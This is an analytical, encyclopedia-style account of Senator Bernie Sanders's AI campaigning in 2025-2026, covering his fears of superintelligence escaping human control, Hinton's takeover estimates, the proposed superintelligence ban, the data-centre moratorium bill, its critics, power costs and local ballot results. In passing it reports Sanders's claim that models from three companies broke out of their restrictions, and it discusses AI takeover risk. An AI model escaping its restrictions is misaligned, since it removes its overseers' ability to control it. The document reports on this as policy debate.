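Two weeks after Georgetown, on 2 December 2025, Sanders raised the subject in his Guardian article. He opened with a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, without saying whose fear it was. He returned to it near the end, as the last of the main questions that he and his staff intended to answer. He cited Hinton for the view that AI will become smarter than humans, and asked whether that "raise[s] the possibility" that people will lose control. He then asked how to stop "that extraordinary threat", which assumes that the answer to the first question is yes.

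On 28 December Sanders went a little further. When Jake Tapper asked him on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) what he feared most, he talked about billionaires, jobs and children who get emotional support from machines, and came to Hinton last. He said that because Hinton thinks AI will soon be smarter than people, the "science fiction fear of AI running the world" was "not quite so outrageous" as people may have thought. This was Sanders's own judgement, though heavily hedged. It also leaves out most of Hinton's reasoning, because a machine smarter than its owners would still need some reason to disobey them.

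Tapper interviewed Hinton separately on the same programme and reminded him of his estimate that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of taking over the world. Hinton called this "a very real fear of mine". When Tapper asked whether the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, Hinton said "I don't know", and listed better health care, education, drugs and materials among the benefits. He wanted government, at a minimum, to require companies to test their chatbots properly before release. Sanders wanted to slow the whole process down and suggested a moratorium on data centres as one way to do it.

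### The objections

Experts disagree about whether AI will escape human control. Sanders acknowledged this in the Gizmodo interview, saying that another person he had consulted was less concerned. Hinton claims agreement among "nearly all" experts only on the prediction that AI will become smarter than people. His odds of a takeover are his own judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. Combs notes that some technology executives and investors dismiss such warnings as the fantasies of "AI doomers".

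Sanders's argument does not depend on experts agreeing about the risk. He told the magazine WIRED that whether the likelihood is 5 per cent, 3 or 8, "we are talking about the future of the entire human race", so somebody ought to act (Drummond (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Saw This Coming*). The arithmetic partly supports him, since a 3 per cent chance of killing eight billion people equals, on average, 240 million deaths. But the same calculation makes almost any imagined catastrophe look urgent, and holding AI back also means giving up benefits, such as the drugs that Hinton expects from it. A small, uncertain risk of extinction easily justifies testing and inspection, but to justify a permanent ban, Sanders also has to show that the ban would lower the risk.

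AI companies can also benefit from fear of AI, because a warning that a product might take over the world makes it sound powerful, and strict rules may keep smaller competitors out. This is a fair reason to discount warnings from executives, which Sanders has relied on more over time. It is a weaker reason to discount Hinton's warnings, because he gave up his job at Google to speak. A motive for making a claim also doesn't make the claim false, and a company trying to sell its product wouldn't choose the remedy Sanders now supports, which is to make the product illegal.

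Hinton and Sanders both also raise more immediate harms, which partly answers a further worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Hinton's first example of what government should prevent was chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. In the Guardian article, all but one of Sanders's main questions were about matters other than extinction, including surveillance, electricity and teenagers' companions. But attention is limited, and by December 2026 Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, was describing the existential risks of AI as the fight Sanders was preparing for the next presidential election.

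Many conservatives were less interested in whether Hinton was right than in competition with China. PJ Media's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Pause* (2025) called the contest to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things a person can, more important than the race for the atomic bomb, because the first country to succeed would have an enormous advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* similarly argued that the US should not hold back while China presses on, whether or not AI will soon be smarter than people. But whether Hinton is right does matter, because if he is, the winner gets a machine it cannot control. A pause by the US alone may hand the advantage to China for nothing if he is wrong.

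Sanders responded by seeking an agreement with China. In 2026 he held an event with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, where he asked whether Hinton was exaggerating. The newsletter Pekingnology, which transcribed the event, also quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard".

Other conservatives were more sympathetic. Hot Air's writer called Sanders a "nutty socialist" but found the exchange with Hinton "pretty worrisome", reasoning that if one of the field's founders was alarmed, there might be good reason for it. Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI* put the remark about science fiction in its headline and reported it without ridicule. The Washington Times (2025) led with workers and billionaires instead.

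On the left, The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* called Sanders "perhaps the loudest voice in America warning of the dangers of AI". The article focused mostly on unemployment, environmental damage and concentrated wealth. It mentioned loss of control only briefly, when discussing a video in which Sanders interviewed staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. Sanders also had admirers among AI-safety researchers, who were concerned mainly with loss of control.

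### The pause, the ban and the "national emergency", 2026

Sanders dropped most of his caution in August 2026, when he wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development and "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* reported that he reminded them that their companies had each promised to stop or pause if their systems became too risky to control safely, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. He said people had already seen "human loss of control", citing incidents in which models from all three companies broke out of their restrictions. Those incidents were serious, but much less so than people permanently losing the ability to shut AI down.

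For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's demand for a pause. None did, but almost none criticised it. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to supporting it, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

The following month Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would stop work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval to deploy such systems. It would ban superintelligence permanently. Anyone who built it could face up to 20 years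 in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence too broadly. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Superintelligence usually means much more than matching people at a broad range of tasks, which some AI on sale in 2026 arguably already does. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want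 to ban. Sanders could tighten the definition, but regulators would still need a way to tell, before a company finishes building a system, that the system will meet it.

Some people who build AI endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted current employees, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought "an existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the present course. Scholz was speaking personally, and endorsements from a handful of volunteers don't show what most researchers think, but they make it harder to dismiss the fear as a sales pitch.

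On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than humans, and that there was "a real possibility" it could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). He was now stating as his own view a worry he had attributed to other people in the Gizmodo interview. He still said he was no expert and acknowledged that the fears might be misplaced, but he would "rather be safe than sorry".

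The declaration had no legal force, since only the president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers and he is due to chair the HELP Committee again. He will then be able to hold hearings on AI, but a different committee has been handling the bill. Few leading Democrats have backed a pause, and Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto any bill Congress passes.

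## The call to stop building AI data centres

Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, a temporary legal halt to building them, in a social media video on 16 December 2025. It was his first known proposal for slowing AI down. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, wrote that Sanders was "likely" the first member of Congress to endorse a national halt.

Sanders spent most of the video on AI itself. According to the computing site Tom's Hardware, he asked who was pushing it so hard, what it would do to the working class, and what happens to children who get emotional support from machines. He ended by calling the moratorium "a start" that would give "democracy a chance to catch up", according to a transcript by the radio station WCBM (2025).

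Environmental groups had asked Congress for the same halt eight days earlier, mostly for other reasons. In Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), more than 230 organisations complained of fossil-fuel pollution, strained water supplies and rising electricity prices. They said this damage added to the harm AI was already doing to society, such as job losses. Davidson noticed that Sanders did not mention the climate when he took up their demand, though Sanders did mention electric bills when he repeated the call in a television interview twelve days later.

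### Why Sanders wanted a halt

By February 2026 Sanders was giving all these reasons together. When the mayor of Denver announced a local moratorium, Sanders said in a statement from his Senate office that people had seen his own proposal as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea", and added, "Well, not anymore." He agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, but gave other reasons for a halt too. He expected AI to eliminate tens of millions of jobs, reported experts' fear that it could escape human control, and objected to a few billionaires making these decisions for everyone else.

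How long a halt should last depends on the reason for it. A halt meant to address electricity bills can end once the pricing is corrected, but one meant to address job loss has to last until there is some way to protect or compensate workers. A data centre that paid for its own power and used little water would be better for people living nearby, but the AI running inside it could replace just as many workers.

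Halting construction to give democracy more time only helps if Congress uses that time. According to VTDigger (2026), Sanders suggested to reporters that Congress had done so little because of at least $150 million in campaign contributions and political spending. That money would still be there during a moratorium. However, a halt would give AI companies a strong reason to want a law passed, which they lack while they can build freely.

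Sanders made the case for delay most directly at Stanford University that February, after several days of meetings with technology executives. He said Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming, and that a moratorium would "slow down the revolution and protect workers", according to Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’*. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, spoke at the same event and shared many of his concerns, but preferred to "steer" AI rather than impose a moratorium. He wanted data centres to rely more on renewable energy and use water efficiently, which would address much of the environmental groups' complaint but very little of Sanders's concern about the speed of AI and its effect on workers.

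### How fewer buildings would slow AI

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights over and over on thousands of specialised chips, and running it takes additional computing for every answer or task. The chips need far more electricity and cooling than an ordinary building can supply, so a company that can't build data centres eventually runs out of room for more. It then has to choose between training its next model and serving its customers. Using AI would probably become more expensive, which would also slow the replacement of workers.

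AI could still advance under a limit on new data centres. Existing centres would keep running, and their owners could install faster chips. Companies could build abroad. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. If they halved the amount needed every year, then after three years the existing centres could do work that would once have taken eight times as many centres. A moratorium might therefore delay dangerous AI without preventing it. The superintelligence bill that Sanders proposed in September 2026 targets AI development directly.

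### The bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez

On 25 March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate, and announced it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts whose equipment is built for very high power or liquid cooling. Work on these sites could neither start nor "proceed", so companies would have to stop building half-finished ones. The bill also bars upgrades to existing centres, which would probably stop owners from fitting faster chips.

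Before building could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or harming the environment;
- let affected communities reject a data centre, deny it government subsidies and make it create union jobs.

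One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The halt is described as temporary, but it has no expiry date and would last until Congress had accepted most of what Sanders wants on AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues for a "time-bound" halt in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, yet it lists this bill as a strong example.

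Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill also tried to address data centre construction abroad by banning exports of chips and other AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. No country appears to have such laws, and the US itself would not have them when the ban began, so American allies would lose access along with China.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. He was its only sponsor, as Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute noted in *Why Democrats Will Shun the Sanders Ocasio-Cortez Data Center Bill*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, had listed "the future of humanity" among the things to protect from harmful AI products. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center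 Moratorium Act* (2026), from her House office, replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although she still spoke of "existential harm". Neither version has become law, and both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027.

### China, jobs and tax revenue

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Democrats. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a moratorium "idiocy" on the day Sanders introduced the bill, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). He said it "simply means China is going to move quicker", and thought it ridiculous to imagine that AI's development could be undone (Latin Times). Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called a moratorium "China First". Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that Fetterman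 also endorsed a warning by Trump's interior secretary, Doug Burgum, that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag". Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to Daly.

Sanders's office replied that the export ban would stop a "global race" to build an AI that destroys jobs or the planet. The ban would slow countries that depend on American chips, but China can make its own, and a ban might push it to make more. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down. Both men said they would support this if other countries slowed down too, and a law that binds only the US does not meet that condition. Warner's objection is therefore serious unless Sanders can get the agreement with China that he has been seeking.

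The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a halt would destroy "hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs", cost local governments billions in taxes and raise costs for households and small firms (KIRO 7). The coalition has an obvious interest in opposing a halt, and many construction jobs end once a data centre is built. Anthony Hudson, a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, told a local outlet that data centres "don't support local job growth", according to Common Dreams. The loss of tax revenue is a stronger objection, because the bill would give nothing to a county that was counting on taxes from a new data centre to pay for its schools.

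### Electricity and who pays for it

Sanders wrote in a December 2025 Guardian article that a "relatively small" AI data centre can use more electricity than 80,000 homes, that the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, will use as much as 750,000 homes, and that Meta's site in Louisiana will use as much as 1.2 million.

An American home draws an average of about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, so 80,000 homes draw roughly 100 megawatts. That is realistic for an AI data centre but too high for a small one. Daly says a typical AI-focused centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the 20-megawatt threshold in Sanders's own bill equals the demand of only about 17,000. By the same conversion, the Abilene figure comes to a steady 900 megawatts and the Louisiana figure to about 1,400. Both are projections for finished sites, and actual use will depend on how much the companies build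 and how heavily they use it.

These figures don't measure customers' bills, which depend partly on who pays for the power stations and lines a utility builds for a data centre. The utility may charge the data centre or spread the cost over all its customers. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, cites a Bloomberg analysis in which power costs rose by 267 per cent over five years in some regions with many data centres. Those are among the worst-hit places, and fuel prices and ageing grids also push costs up. Still, Duke Energy expects data centres and other large users to account for more than 80 per cent of the new demand it must meet, according to North Carolina's justice department.

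Many of Sanders's critics would rather change who pays for data centres' power than stop building them. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and other companies promised Trump they would build or buy new power for their data centres and cover the cost of upgrading the grid. Sanders answered that voters need more than voluntary assurances. In the House, Democrat Kathy Castor acknowledged that local governments were sending resolutions against AI data centres, but said "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, which quoted her, described a bill under which states would consider making large users pay the full cost of new power stations and lines, though state regulators could decline to do so.

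Pricing rules are a good answer to the complaint about bills only if they are binding. Even then, they may not fully protect households, because a data centre that pays for its own power lines can still drive up the price of electricity where supply is short. Pricing rules also do not address water use, noise, land use, job losses or loss of control.

### Local halts, polls and the November 2026 votes

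The proposal won much more support in towns than in Congress. By late March 2026, according to Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums and 12 states were considering them. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 per cent to 14 (CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026)). The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects.

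In a survey that March, 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Politico's *Poll* (2026) shows that opposition to an AI data centre within three miles of home rose from 28 per cent in January to half in October.

On 3 November, voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) covered more measures and put the count at 46 of 47. The results included outright bans, bans on large centres and six-month moratoriums in Maine. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters overturned the rezoning of land for a data centre, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota,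 where voters rejected a review requirement for large industrial projects in general. The results exaggerate how one-sided national opinion is, because only about 260,000 people voted on the measures, mostly in places where data centres were already an issue.

Voters were more worried about the local effects of data centres than about AI. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were about AI. A TrueDot poll, which Lundry cites, found much the same, with 23 per cent naming electricity bills as their main worry about data centres and 15 per cent naming harms from AI. OpenAI paid for that poll and would benefit from such a finding, but Gallup's results support it.

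Trump's most loyal supporters clearly distinguish between developing AI and building data centres near their homes. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55 per cent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and only 27 per cent wanted a pause. Yet more of them opposed a data centre within ten miles of home than supported one. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry reports, New Jersey voters split evenly on data centres nationally, but 65 per cent opposed one in their own town. Neither result suggests that people who oppose a local data centre do so to slow AI.

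Sanders had argued since December that ordinary people had no say in how companies build AI, and that argument does fit the voters' mood. In the TrueDot poll, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who cited the data centres.

After the election, politicians in both parties moved towards Sanders's position. Josh Hawley urged his fellow Senate Republicans to act on a moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Days later, leading and incoming House Democrats also called for a national halt (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). The Senate, however, was closer to changing who pays for data centres' power than to halting construction. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to open debate on a broad energy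 bill that would make AI companies and data-centre developers cover their sites' power and grid costs, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*. This measure might satisfy people who oppose data centres mainly because of their electricity bills.
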